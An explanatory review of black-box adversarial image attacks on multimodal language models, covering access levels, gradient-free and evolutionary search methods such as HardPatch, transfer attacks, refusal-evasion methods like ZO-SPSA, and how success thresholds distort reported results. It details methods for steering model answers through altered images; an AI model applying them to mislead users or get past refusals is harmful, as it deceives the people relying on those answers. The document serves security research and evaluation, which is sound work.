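# Black-box attacks on multimodal language models that observe only generated text

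## What can an attacker do who sees only the generated text?

A multimodal language model accepts images, and sometimes sound or video, along with text, and answers in text. For example, someone can send it a photograph with a question and read the reply. Researchers have known since 2013 that small, deliberate changes to an image can make an image classifier fail, and multimodal models have the same weakness. An attacker can alter a photograph of a dog so slightly that a person doesn't notice, and the model may describe a fish instead.

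How hard an attack is depends on what the attacker can see. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can calculate which pixels to change. Most people who use a commercial model have text-only access, meaning they can send an image and a prompt and read the generated text, but see no probabilities, gradients or weights. Some papers call this the hard-label setting.

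### From an image and a prompt to an answer

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) describes the three parts of most current models. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers called embeddings, a projection module maps those embeddings into the space where the language model represents words, and the language model writes the answer.

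Muse Glimmer, for example, is a model with about 30 billion parameters that Meta released openly in October 2026. Its encoder cuts an image of 448 × 448 pixels into 1,024 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, then merges each block of four neighbours, leaving 256 "visual tokens" (Meta's Muse Glimmer team, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, 2026). A small network converts each visual token into 6,656 numbers, as many as the language model uses for a piece of text. From then on, the language model processes picture and words in the same way.

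A token is the unit of text, a word or part of a word, that the model generates one at a time. In the usual arrangement, which *DEX-AR* (2026) sets out for models of this type, the visual tokens come first, then the tokens of the prompt, then the answer as it grows. At each step the language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (202,048 of them in Muse Glimmer). The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. If x is the image, c the prompt and y the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product, and *CWCD* (2026), a paper on generating radiology reports, relies on the same step-by-step rule:

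p(y | x, c) = p(y₁ | x, c) × p(y₂ | x, c, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, c, y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor depends on the image, so a change to the pixels can affect any word of the answer. Each factor also depends on any earlier words of the answer, so an attacker who can fix the opening words can influence every later token, whatever the image shows. Opening words fixed by someone other than the model are called an answer prefix, and supplying them through an interface is called prefilling.

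The prompt, c, can also be placeholder context, meaning text, symbols or prompts that stand in for missing or withheld content and take their role from what surrounds them. For example, in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an empty-set sign in place of the prompt when the model's task is only to caption an image.

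### The attacker's problem

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, state the problem in a form that fits every level of access. With the prompt written in, it reads:

find x′ such that M(x′, c) ∈ G, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here M is the model, x the original image, x′ the altered one, and G the set of answers that satisfy the attacker. The second condition sets the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets every value move up or down by at most 16. Other rules instead permit large changes in a few places. Ai and colleagues, for example, replace selected squares of the picture with noise.

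The set G can be wide or narrow. In an untargeted attack the attacker wants any wrong answer: the photograph shows a dog, and the model may call it a fish, a lamp or a bus. In a targeted attack the attacker has chosen the answer beforehand, and only "fish", or something that means fish, will do. (Deciding which answers mean fish is a problem of its own.)

Targeted attacks are much harder than untargeted ones. Zini and colleagues attacked four small open models using the weights of their image encoders. For the targeted attacks, they paired 1,000 images at random with 1,000 others and tried to make each model describe the second image when shown the first. At a budget of 0.05, about 13/255, untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model. Targeted attacks succeeded 41% of the time on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Quadrupling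 the budget did not improve the targeted attack on Phi. So a high success rate at spoiling a model's answers is weak evidence that an attacker can dictate them, even with far more access than the generated text.

### What the weights give and text withholds

With the weights in hand, the attacker can replace the yes-or-no condition "the answer is in G" with a number that changes smoothly. Let t be the target text, made of tokens t₁ to tₙ. The attacker computes the loss

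L(x′) = −log p(t₁ | x′, c) − log p(t₂ | x′, c, t₁) − … − log p(tₙ | x′, c, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

which falls as the target becomes more probable. Each term takes the earlier target words as given, even if the model would not have generated them. Calculus then gives the gradient: for each pixel, how much a tiny change would raise or lower L. The attacker shifts every pixel a little in the direction that lowers L, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats.

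Gradient-based attacks work better on images than on text because colour values are nearly continuous, while words are discrete. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) point out in *Jailbreak in Pieces* that such attacks carry the gradient from the language model's output all the way back to the pixels, which requires white-box access, meaning possession of the model's weights.

An attacker who sees only the generated text can miss progress that the model's probabilities would reveal. Suppose the prompt asks for the animal in one word, and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "fish", the attacker's target, 0.001. The attacker tries three altered images, which raise "fish" to 0.002, 0.02 and 0.2, with "dog" still ahead each time. The loss for "fish" drops from 6.9 to 6.2, then 3.9, then 1.6. An attacker who can read the probabilities knows to keep the third image. If the service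 always returns the likeliest token, an attacker with text-only access gets "dog" for the original and all three altered images, and can't tell which one to keep.

Many services choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability. An attacker could in principle send the same image repeatedly and count how often "fish" appears, but even a small comparison would take many queries. Sending the original image and the first altered one 10,000 times each would produce "fish" roughly 10 and 20 times. Some services also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, and then the count stays at zero.

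An attacker who sees only the generated text must find another source of feedback or work without it. Ai and colleagues measure how much the answer's meaning changes when part of the image changes. Zhang and colleagues ask the attacked model which of two images is closer to the goal. Other attackers use no feedback and either prepare the image on a surrogate model they fully control or write readable instructions into the picture. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) takes the latter approach but states the same aim as a gradient attack, which is to make the target text as probable as possible within a pixel limit.

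### Levels of access

Between full possession of a model and no contact with it lie several intermediate positions.

| Access | What the attacker can use | Who has it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Gradients of the target's probability, down to each pixel | Anyone who downloads an open-weight model; staff of the developer |
| Image encoder only | Gradients of the image's embedding, but not of the answer | Anyone, if the system uses a published encoder and the attacker knows which |
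| Token probabilities | A number that shows whether a change helped | Open-weight users; API customers, for some models and settings |
| Text plus a chosen answer prefix | The text that follows opening words of the attacker's choice | Open-weight users; API customers where the provider allows prefilling |
| Text only, with queries | The answers to images and prompts of the attacker's choice | Any API customer or user of a chat service |
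| No queries at all | Surrogate models, or words written in the image | A stranger who posts an image that someone else's model will process |

The second row matters because developers reuse encoders. *Jailbreak in Pieces* notes that builders of multimodal models typically take a ready-made encoder and leave it unchanged when they attach it to a language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes three models of Google's Gemma family that all use the same encoder of about 417 million parameters. An attacker with a copy of that encoder can alter the dog photograph until its embedding lies close to that of a fish photograph, without using any of the three language models. Running the encoder also takes little compute. In the four models that Zini and colleagues attacked, the encoder made up between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters.

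The two middle rows depend on providers' decisions, which change. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, in its API reference, says that the available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message rejecting a request for token probabilities from reasoning models. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a customer reports getting them from both models with reasoning switched off. A customer can therefore gain or lose score access, which is access to numbers such as token probabilities, by changing a setting. Zhang and colleagues give Anthropic's Claude API as an example of a service that returns text without such numbers.

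Prefilling has become less common on Anthropic's models. The company once recommended it to customers, in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, as a way to enforce a format or skip a preamble. By April 2026, the software firm Agno was adapting its product to the change, and its *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) states that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefilling. A customer using Claude Opus 4.7 through the cloud company Databricks got an error to the same effect, which cormierjohn posted on that company's forum in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*. People who run open-weight models on their own machines can still prefill, because they control the whole token sequence.

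### Who writes the prompt?

The table doesn't show whether anyone besides the attacker reads the model's answer, which affects how much a reported success matters. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can send any prompt along with the image, which describes an API customer well enough. But a customer who makes a model call a dog a fish achieves little if no one else reads the answer.

A seller might post a product photograph on a marketplace where shoppers use AI assistants. The seller controls only the image. A shopper, or the company behind the assistant, writes the prompt, and the seller never sees the answer. In their survey of the field, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) observe that attacks on a model's correctness typically run under innocent prompts of this kind, where the user asks an ordinary question and gets a false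 description.

The seller can still open an account with the same model beforehand, test versions of the photograph under their own prompts, and post the one that works. Because the seller doesn't know which prompt c will accompany the photograph, they want M(x′, c) ∈ G for as many likely prompts as possible. The marketplace may also shrink or recompress the photograph before the model receives it, and the model's own software may resize it again, as Muse Glimmer's does to fit its grid of patches. An experiment in which the attacker also writes the final prompt tests an easier attack than this one.

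### What "black-box" covers

Most research relevant to text-only access is presented as "black-box", but the term doesn't reliably indicate what an attacker needs. Jain and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who can interact with the system only through queries and has no access to its internals. They tabulate the set-ups of 65 studies and class 36 as black-box. Their category includes both attacks that search by querying the model and transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares the image on surrogate models and then sends it to the target model.

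Papers variously label access to the image encoder alone as white-box, gray-box, or black-box. Zini and colleagues call it white-box because they hold the encoder's weights, while Ai and colleagues and Jain and colleagues call it gray-box. Shayegani and colleagues describe their attack, which needs the encoder, as having black-box access to the language model. Each label is defensible by its own definition, but comparing success rates by label means comparing attackers with different access.

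Papers also disagree about whether an attacker who sees token probabilities is black-box. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, classify an attacker who can read logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, as gray-box, but many papers classify that attacker as black-box. Outside security, *Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Vision-Language Models* (2023), which is about adapting models to new tasks, had already objected that methods described as black-box still required logits and embeddings.

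*Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, 2026) presents ZO-SPSA, a method for getting past a model's refusals. The paper describes it as working through "input-output interactions" without knowledge of the model, but its loss formula requires probabilities that an attacker can't read directly from the generated text. ZO-SPSA avoids gradients by making two slightly different copies of the image, computing the loss for each, and using the difference to estimate how to change the image. The loss is the negative log-probability of fixed target texts, so the attacker must know the probability the model assigns to texts it may never generate.

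ZO-SPSA does not need gradients, but its small step size is another sign that it needs score access. Guan and colleagues set the scale of the difference between the two copies of the image at 0.0001, far less than one step of colour in an ordinary image file, so saving the copies as such files would normally round the difference away. Even if the difference survived, a service that returns the most likely token would nearly always give the same answer for both copies, and the gradient estimate would be zero. Neither problem arose in the experiments, which ran three open models on the researchers' own hardware.

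Chen, Wang and Wei (2024), in *Zer0-Jack*, use a closely related estimate and are more explicit about its limitations. They state that the method needs output logits or probabilities, so it cannot directly attack the web versions of commercial models or APIs that do not return these values. They suggest that an attack on those systems should work from the generated responses instead.

In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues used altered images to attack multimodal language models while observing only the generated text, without a surrogate model or scores. Ai and colleagues, writing in November 2026, overlook this work when they call their own method the first hard-label attack on such models. Their attack runs a small text encoder on the attacker's side to compare answers, but it takes only text from the attacked model.

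## When does an answer count as the one the attacker chose?

A targeted attack succeeds when the model's answer falls in the set G, and each study has to decide which answers belong in G. If an attacker alters a photograph of a dog to make the model answer "fish", the model usually writes a sentence rather than just that word, so someone has to judge whether the sentence is close enough. Researchers use at least six tests for this, and an answer can pass some and fail others.

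### Six tests applied to one answer

Suppose the attacker wants a model to describe the dog photograph as if it were another picture, one captioned "A fish in a glass bowl on a table." The model answers, "A dog looks at a fish in a bowl."

| Test | What counts as success | Result for this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The answer is the target text, character for character | Fails |
| Tool call | The model calls the right tool with the right arguments, such as a photo-tagging tool with the tag "fish" | Fails, because the answer is ordinary prose |
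| Yes or no about a label | The model answers yes to "Does this image contain a fish but not a dog?" | Fails, if the model is consistent with its own description |
| Keywords | The answer contains "fish", "bowl" and "table", or enough of them | Two of three: passes "at least one" and "more than half", fails "all" |
| Text-embedding similarity | A text encoder gives the answer and the target similar lists of numbers | Depends on the encoder and the threshold |
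| Judge model | Another model rates the two texts as similar in meaning | With a rating of 0.4, passes a threshold of 0.3 and fails one of 0.5 |

Exact match is the easiest test to apply, but it is also the hardest for an attack to pass. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) define the attacker's goal as an exact match but then set it aside as intractable. Ai and colleagues also define targeted success as an exact match, but they report average similarities, and their search stops once similarity passes 0.8, so their results don't show how often a model returned the exact target text.

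Exactness matters most when software acts on the answer. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) count a tool call as a success only if the model uses its native call format with the exact tool and arguments. The attack fails if the model only announces the call or writes Python code that would make it. They use a judge model to guide their search but a fixed rule to decide final success, so an input that only exploits the judge's mistakes doesn't count.

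Zhang and colleagues use yes-or-no questions. Their targeted test follows the pattern in the table, and their untargeted test asks whether the image contains a dog and counts "no" as success. The answers are easy to score, but the targeted question already contains the word "fish" and allows only two answers. A model that says yes might never mention a fish when a user asks for a description. A "no" to the dog question may only mean that the model can't make out the animal.

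Keyword tests work on free descriptions. Li and colleagues used one to evaluate M-Attack, their method of preparing images on surrogate models, on 100 images. They labelled each target image by hand with words such as "kid, eating, cake", had GPT-4o look for those words or close equivalents in the answer, and reviewed a fifth of the results themselves. When GPT-4o was also the model under attack, its answers matched at least one keyword for 82% of the images, more than half for 54%, and all of them for 13%. Under the judge-model test, the success rate was 95%.

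In that test, the attacked model describes both the altered image and the target image, and GPT-4o rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Its instructions assign 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions of the same subject that differ in perspective or lack details, and 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that are "related but not highly similar". Li and colleagues count any score above 0.3 as a success, so the "over 90%" in their paper's subtitle can include answers rated as only related.

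### How much the threshold matters

Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, use nearly the same instructions but set the main threshold at 0.5 and also report results at 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. They compared M-Attack with their own FRA-Attack, which also prepares images on surrogate models, using 1,000 image pairs and a budget of 16/255. Each row below gives results for a single set of answers, with only the threshold changing.

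| Attack and model | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 (main test) | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 24.0% | 13.5% | 0.6% | 0.272 |
| FRA-Attack, GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 3.3% | 0.427 |
| M-Attack, Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5% | 49.2% | 29.1% | 3.0% | 0.433 |
| FRA-Attack, Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% | 0.613 |

M-Attack succeeds on GPT-5.2 in about half of attempts or about one in 170, depending on the threshold for counting an answer as a success. The newer FRA-Attack's success rate is about twice M-Attack's at a threshold of 0.5 and more than five times at 0.9, although the gap shrinks from 23 percentage points to 3.

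The threshold can even change how methods rank. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, FRA-Attack beats M-Attack-V2, a successor to M-Attack, by 67.4% to 65.9% at a threshold of 0.5, but loses by 45.5% to 48.6% at 0.7. These figures come from Yuan and colleagues, who nevertheless write that the order is consistent across thresholds.

The judge's ratings are also coarser than a scale from 0 to 1 suggests. In a larger run on 1,000 images, Li and colleagues report that M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3, 61.4% at both 0.4 and 0.5, 39.9% at both 0.6 and 0.7, and 5.6% at 0.9. As the judge, GPT-4o therefore seems to have given almost no ratings in some ranges and many in others. Raising the threshold by 0.1 can leave the success rate unchanged or lower it by about 25 percentage points.

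If an attacker only wants the model to say that the picture shows a fish, 0.5 is the most defensible of these thresholds, because it is the lowest score at which the judge's instructions require the same subject. A threshold of 0.9 requires nearly identical meaning, which two accurate descriptions of the same photograph might not reach. If the attacker needs particular words, only an exact match should count as success.

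### Why an average similarity is not a success rate

An average score of 0.5 could come from ten answers that all score 0.5, or from five that score 0.9 and five that score 0.1. At a threshold of 0.8, the first set has no successes and the second has five.

In Yuan and colleagues' results, M-Attack's average similarity was slightly higher on Gemma 3 27B than on Gemini 3 Flash (0.318 against 0.310), but its success rate at the main threshold was lower (18.9% against 26.8%).

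An average similarity also needs to be compared with the average before the attack. Text encoders seldom give two unrelated sentences a similarity of zero, since both may be short, in English and about a picture. In Ai and colleagues' experiments, the answers to unaltered images already had an average similarity of 0.37 to 0.52 to the target, the word "Unknown", compared with 0.80 to 0.88 after the attack. A reader who saw only the second range would overestimate the attack's effect. Replacing one text encoder with another mattered much less, changing the averages by less than 0.01.

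Judge models need the same baseline. Yuan and colleagues ran four older attacks on 100 of their image pairs. At the main threshold, these attacks succeeded on at most 2% of pairs against nearly every model, but on 9% to 16% against Gemma 3 27B. At a threshold of 0.3, their success rates on Gemma were between 54% and 68%. At 0.9, one of the four reached 10% on Gemma, slightly above FRA-Attack's 9.5%.

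Attacks that fail almost everywhere else probably didn't determine half of Gemma's answers. Gemma may have described many of the altered and target images in similar, general terms, which would raise the ratings with or without an attack. Comparing its descriptions of the *unaltered* images with its descriptions of the targets would test this, but the results tables don't include this comparison.

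Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, report results more fully. They attack AI assistants that store a user's pictures and recall them in later conversations. They run each test with the original picture, the altered picture, and the real target picture. The third condition gives a rough ceiling, because an altered dog photograph should seldom produce more fish answers than a photograph of a fish.

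Averaged over five memory systems, the altered pictures led to answers resembling the target in 61.6% of tests, compared with 67.9% for the real target pictures. The altered pictures lowered the share of correct answers by only about 17 percentage points, but the real target pictures lowered it by only about 18. The small drop therefore reflects the questions more than the attack, since the assistants could answer many of them from the text of the conversation, whatever the picture showed.

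### Labels and strings

The tests also differ in how many outputs the attacker has to rule out. Chen and colleagues note that a classifier picks one of K labels, while a language model with a vocabulary of N tokens can produce N^L different strings of length L. They suggest this difference may explain why targeted attacks prepared on surrogate models transfer so poorly to multimodal language models.

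The standard ImageNet classification task has 1,000 labels, while Muse Glimmer's vocabulary of 202,048 tokens allows about 41 billion strings of two tokens and about 10^53 strings of ten. A yes-or-no question reduces the number of expected answers to two.

However, the count alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because most of those strings are gibberish that a model is very unlikely to generate, and many of the sensible ones mention a fish. The attacker can succeed in many ways if G contains every sentence that means "this is a fish", but a single wrong character may be enough to fail if G contains only one tool call with fixed arguments. The argument therefore applies fully to exact match and tool calls, and much less to keywords or a lenient judge.

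### How much a small study can show

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on 57 ImageNet images. Using only the generated text, their untargeted attack succeeded on 50.8% of them with GPT-4o mini, which corresponds to 29 images. If p is the observed success rate and n the number of images, an approximate 95% interval for the underlying rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 29/57 = 0.509 and n = 57, the standard error is 0.066 and the 95% margin of error is 0.13. The interval runs from roughly 38% to 64%, so the result is consistent with a true success rate of either 40% or 60%.

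The same attack succeeded on 26 images (45.6%) with Claude Haiku 3.5, three fewer than with GPT-4o mini. That difference is too small to show which model is more vulnerable. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, the attack succeeded on eight images (14.0%), 21 fewer than with GPT-4o mini, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

With Yuan and colleagues' 1,000 pairs, the margin of error around FRA-Attack's 46.9% on GPT-5.2 is only about 3 points. An attack with a measured success rate of zero may still work occasionally, since one with a true rate of 3% would fail on all of 100 images about one time in twenty.

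These intervals account only for chance in which images a study drew, not for how researchers selected them. Zhang and colleagues, for example, kept only images that every model they attacked recognised correctly. That gives a clean baseline of 0%, but the results may not carry over to photographs that a model often misidentifies even without an attack.

### What a comparable report needs

Two similar figures above, 50.8% for Zhang and colleagues on GPT-4o mini and 46.9% for Yuan and colleagues on GPT-5.2, measure very different things.

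| | Zhang and colleagues, 50.8% | Yuan and colleagues, 46.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Untargeted: the model denies that the labelled object is there | Targeted: the model describes a chosen second image |
| Test | "No" to a yes-or-no question | Judge's rating above 0.5 |
| Perturbation budget | 32/255 | 16/255 |
| Queries to the attacked model | Up to 1,000 per image | None while preparing the image |
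| Images | 57 | 1,000 pairs |
| Clean baseline | 0% | None in the results tables |
| Date | October 2025 | May 2026 |

Reports that leave out any of these entries are hard to compare. The perturbation budget alone can decide the result. In a smaller test on 100 pairs, FRA-Attack's average success rate over three commercial models rose from 4% at a budget of 4/255 to 28% at 8/255, 60% at 16/255 and 80% at 32/255.

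The exact model version and the date of the test matter because results don't carry over from one version to the next. At a threshold of 0.5, Li and colleagues measured M-Attack's success rate at 61.4% on GPT-4o and 5.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A year later, Yuan and colleagues measured it at 24.0% on GPT-5.2 and 49.2% on Claude Opus 4.6. By 2026, the attack was succeeding more often on the Claude model than on the GPT model, the reverse of the earlier result, although the two studies may differ in their target images and other details.

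## How can text answers guide changes to an image?

A text encoder can score answers during an attack. The attacker sends an altered dog photograph, reads the answer, and uses the encoder to compare it with the target, "A fish in a glass bowl." An answer about an animal in a bowl should score higher than one about a dog on a rug, even though neither mentions a fish. The encoder runs on the attacker's own computer, so scoring requires no extra queries. The attacker tries small changes to the image and adjusts it in the directions that raise the score.

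### From scores to a direction

Let g(a) be the list of numbers that the encoder produces for a text a, scaled to length 1. The similarity of two texts is then the dot product of their lists. The attacker wants to make

F(x′) = g(M(x′, c)) · g(t)

as large as possible within the perturbation budget. With the model's weights, an attacker can follow an exact gradient. With text-only access, the random gradient-free estimator offers a substitute. The attacker draws N random directions δ₁ to δ_N, each with one number for every colour value in the image, moves the image a distance σ along each direction, and queries the model with every result. The estimate is

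∇F(x′) ≈ (1 / Nσ) × Σₙ [F(x′ + σδₙ) − F(x′)] δₙ

If F is smooth, a small move along δₙ changes the score by about σ times the slope in that direction, so each bracket measures how steeply the score rises along δₙ. Multiplying each direction by its bracket and averaging the results recovers the gradient, as long as the numbers in δₙ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

Take an "image" of only two colour values, with σ = 8 and four probes. The model answers "A dog on a rug" to the current image, which scores 0.40. (All the scores in this example are invented.)

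| Probe | Change to the two values | Answer | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8, +8 | A dog on a wet rug | 0.42 | +0.02 |
| 2 | +8, −8 | An animal in a glass bowl | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| 3 | −8, +8 | A dog on a rug | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | −8, −8 | A dog on a rug | 0.40 | 0 |

The weighted sum is 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12 for the first value and 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08 for the second. Dividing by Nσ = 32 gives an estimated gradient of (0.00375, −0.0025), so the attacker should raise the first value and lower the second. A common update uses only the gradient's signs and shifts each value by one colour level. The attacker then trims any change that exceeds the budget and starts again with new probes.

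A real image is much harder. A 224 × 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values, and 100 probes can explore only a tiny part of that space. Even if F were perfectly smooth, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient would be only about 0.026, where 1 means the same direction. A random direction would typically reach about 0.003 and would be as likely to lower F as to raise it. The estimate is therefore roughly ten times better than a random guess, but still very rough.

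### Why the score often doesn't move

F isn't smooth. As in the earlier one-word example, a region of slightly different images can get the same answer, and then every difference in the formula is zero. If one probe in 200 changes the answer, a round of 100 probes has a 61% chance of returning the original answer every time and giving the attacker no direction.

The estimator's approximation improves as σ shrinks, but larger probes are more likely to cross a boundary where the text changes, so the attacker has to compromise. With a large σ and normally distributed directions, the formula estimates the gradient of a blurred version of F, which is the average score over images scattered around the current one. That average can slope even where F itself is flat. However, improving the average doesn't guarantee a better answer for the current image.

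An exact-match score can't guide an attack because it stays at zero until the attack succeeds. Liu, Yang and colleagues therefore use similarity to the target text in *Pandora's Box* (2024). Similarity helps only if the model gives intermediate answers, as it sometimes does. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Zhao, Pang and colleagues altered a painting of sunflowers until a model described a red and black bird on a branch. When they added random noise to the altered image, the model first described the bird on a sunflower and then, with more noise, only sunflowers. An attacker trying to change the description from sunflowers to the bird could treat the bird on a sunflower as a sign of progress.

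If the service picks tokens at random, two answers to the same image can also differ by chance. The attacker then has to repeat queries or accept that some apparent improvements are luck.

### What queries added to a transfer attack

The sunflower painting came from a two-stage attack. In the transfer stage, Zhao and colleagues picked a random target caption for each original image, used Stable Diffusion to generate a picture from the caption, and altered the original until a surrogate image encoder gave it an embedding close to that of the generated picture.

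The second stage started from the result and used the gradient-free estimator for eight steps of 100 probes each, or about 800 queries per image, with a budget of 8/255. The attacker couldn't change the prompt, which was always "what is the content of this image?" Here σ was also 8 colour levels, so about a third of the values in each probe moved by more than the budget, which applied only to the finished image.

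The scores below are average similarities to the target caption over five versions of the text encoder CLIP.

| Attacked model | Clean image | After the transfer stage | After the query stage | Gain from queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 | 0.091 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 | 0.043 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 | 0.315 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 0.095 |
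| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 | 0.142 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 | 0.092 |

The query stage raised the score on every model, and it helped most where the transfer stage had barely raised it. On LLaVA, the transfer stage added 0.012 and the queries added 0.142. But LLaVA's final average of 0.542 is closer to the clean baseline than to a perfect match.

Zhao and colleagues also varied how they split the budget of 8 between the two stages, using UniDiffuser. One run gave the whole budget to the query stage, so it was a targeted attack that used only returned text and a text encoder. Using both stages worked best.

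Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, Attend, Attack*, object that the two-stage attack depends on using the attacked model's own image encoder as the surrogate. They tested the attack on two older captioning models. On one, ViT-GPT2, clean images scored 0.640. With a different encoder as the surrogate, the score was 0.639 after the transfer stage and 0.651 after the queries. With the model's own encoder, it was 0.821 after the transfer stage and 0.832 after the queries.

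The objection fits BLIP, which Zhao and colleagues used both as a surrogate and as an attacked model. It fits LLaVA and Img2Prompt less well, since queries made large gains there from a starting point barely better than the clean image. It is unclear why queries added only about 0.01 in the later tests. The difference may arise because the two studies attacked different models, or because a reimplementation often performs worse than the original method.

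### Searches without a gradient

Zeng and colleagues use an evolutionary search instead of a gradient. They keep a population of 40 altered images and combine them to make new ones. A new image replaces its parent if the model's answer to it is at least as close to the target. Because ties count, the images can keep changing while the answers stay the same, until some answer changes. The search also uses a surrogate classifier to decide which parts of the image to alter.

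Their method reached a similarity of 0.952 on ViT-GPT2, partly because it chooses an easy target. The attacker first alters the image at random, collects words that the model produces, and builds the target sentence from them. If some altered dog photographs produce "bowl" and "water", for example, a target with those words is easier to reach. With randomly chosen target words, the similarity fell to 0.795. The method also allowed an *average* change of 25 colour levels per value, about three times the *largest* change that Zhao and colleagues allowed.

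An attacker who only wants a wrong answer can avoid the flat region by starting from an image that the model already gets wrong. *B-AVIBench* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) adds noise to an image until the model fails its task, then reduces the noise as far as possible while the answer stays wrong. This requires only a yes-or-no test of each answer. The paper applied the method to 14 open models, with at most 1,500 queries per image. A targeted version would have to start from an image that already produces the target answer, such as a photograph of a fish, and make it more like the dog image while the model kept answering "fish".

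Liu and colleagues search for one square of noise that pushes the answer toward a chosen text on any image it covers, whatever the prompt. They allow 70,000 queries for the search and test candidate squares on 500 images with prompts from three tasks. Their main target was the word "Unknown", but "A photo of a cat" worked about as well, with an average similarity of 0.852 on LLaVA. An attacker who can reuse one square on thousands of images can justify far more queries than one who has to run a new search for each image.

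### How HardPatch chooses and changes squares

HardPatch, an attack by Ai and colleagues, returns to altering one image at a time but searches only a few squares of it. To rank the squares, the attacker first divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid, blacks out one square at a time, and sends the 49 resulting images to the model. A square's importance is 1 − S, where S is the similarity between the new answer and the original. In a photo of a dog on a rug, blacking out a piece of rug might not change the answer, giving an importance of 0, while blacking out the dog's muzzle might change "dog" to "animal", giving a higher importance.

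In the second stage, the attacker fills the most important square with random noise and adjusts it over 100 steps. At each step, the attacker tries 200 small changes and averages those that bring the answer closer to the target than the current image does. The attacker then scales this average to a fixed length and adds it to the noise. The attack stops if the answer's similarity to the target exceeds 0.8 after the 100 steps. Otherwise, it continues with the next square, up to a total of four, which cover about 8% of the picture.

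Counting wins ignores how much each probe improved the score. In the two-value example, probes 1 and 2 both count as 1, and their directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), average to (1, 0). HardPatch would raise the first value and leave the second alone, although probe 2 improved the score five times as much as probe 1. But counting wins also prevents a single unusual answer from dominating the average. HardPatch still has the flat-region problem. If none of the 200 changes helps, its update formula divides zero by zero, so a working program needs an extra rule, such as drawing new noise.

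Ranking the squares takes only 49 queries and makes a large difference. On MS-COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, choosing the four squares by rank gave an average similarity of 0.845 over four models and three tasks, compared with 0.702 for choosing them at random. But the ranking tests each square alone. If the dog's head spans two squares, hiding either one may leave the answer unchanged, and both will then rank low. Testing every pair would take another 1,176 queries, and testing every group of four would take more than 200,000.

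Blacked-out squares without noise scored only 0.46 to 0.48, so hiding part of the picture doesn't explain the result. A further control would be to fill the top four squares with random noise and leave it unadjusted. Without this, it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the second stage's feedback and how much from placing any noise on the most important parts of the image.

### What the HardPatch scores show

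Ai and colleagues report average similarities of 0.80 to 0.88 for the target "Unknown" on four older open models: BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. These scores are so uniform partly because of the stopping rule. Ending a search soon after an answer passes 0.8 tends to produce averages a little above 0.8, even if a longer search could do better.

The averages on commercial models were 0.759 for GPT-4V and 0.772 for Claude 3.5. Both are below 0.8, so some answers failed the attack's own test, but the results don't show how many. They also don't include scores for clean images on those two models.

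These scores measure similarity rather than exact matches, and how much they mean depends on the target. A model might produce something close to "Unknown", "I am sorry", "I do not know" or "I cannot answer" simply because a picture is damaged. The fifth target, a single noun unrelated to such responses, still scored 0.78 to 0.85, which suggests that the attack can do more than prevent a model from answering. A random caption like those Zhao and colleagues used would test this better.

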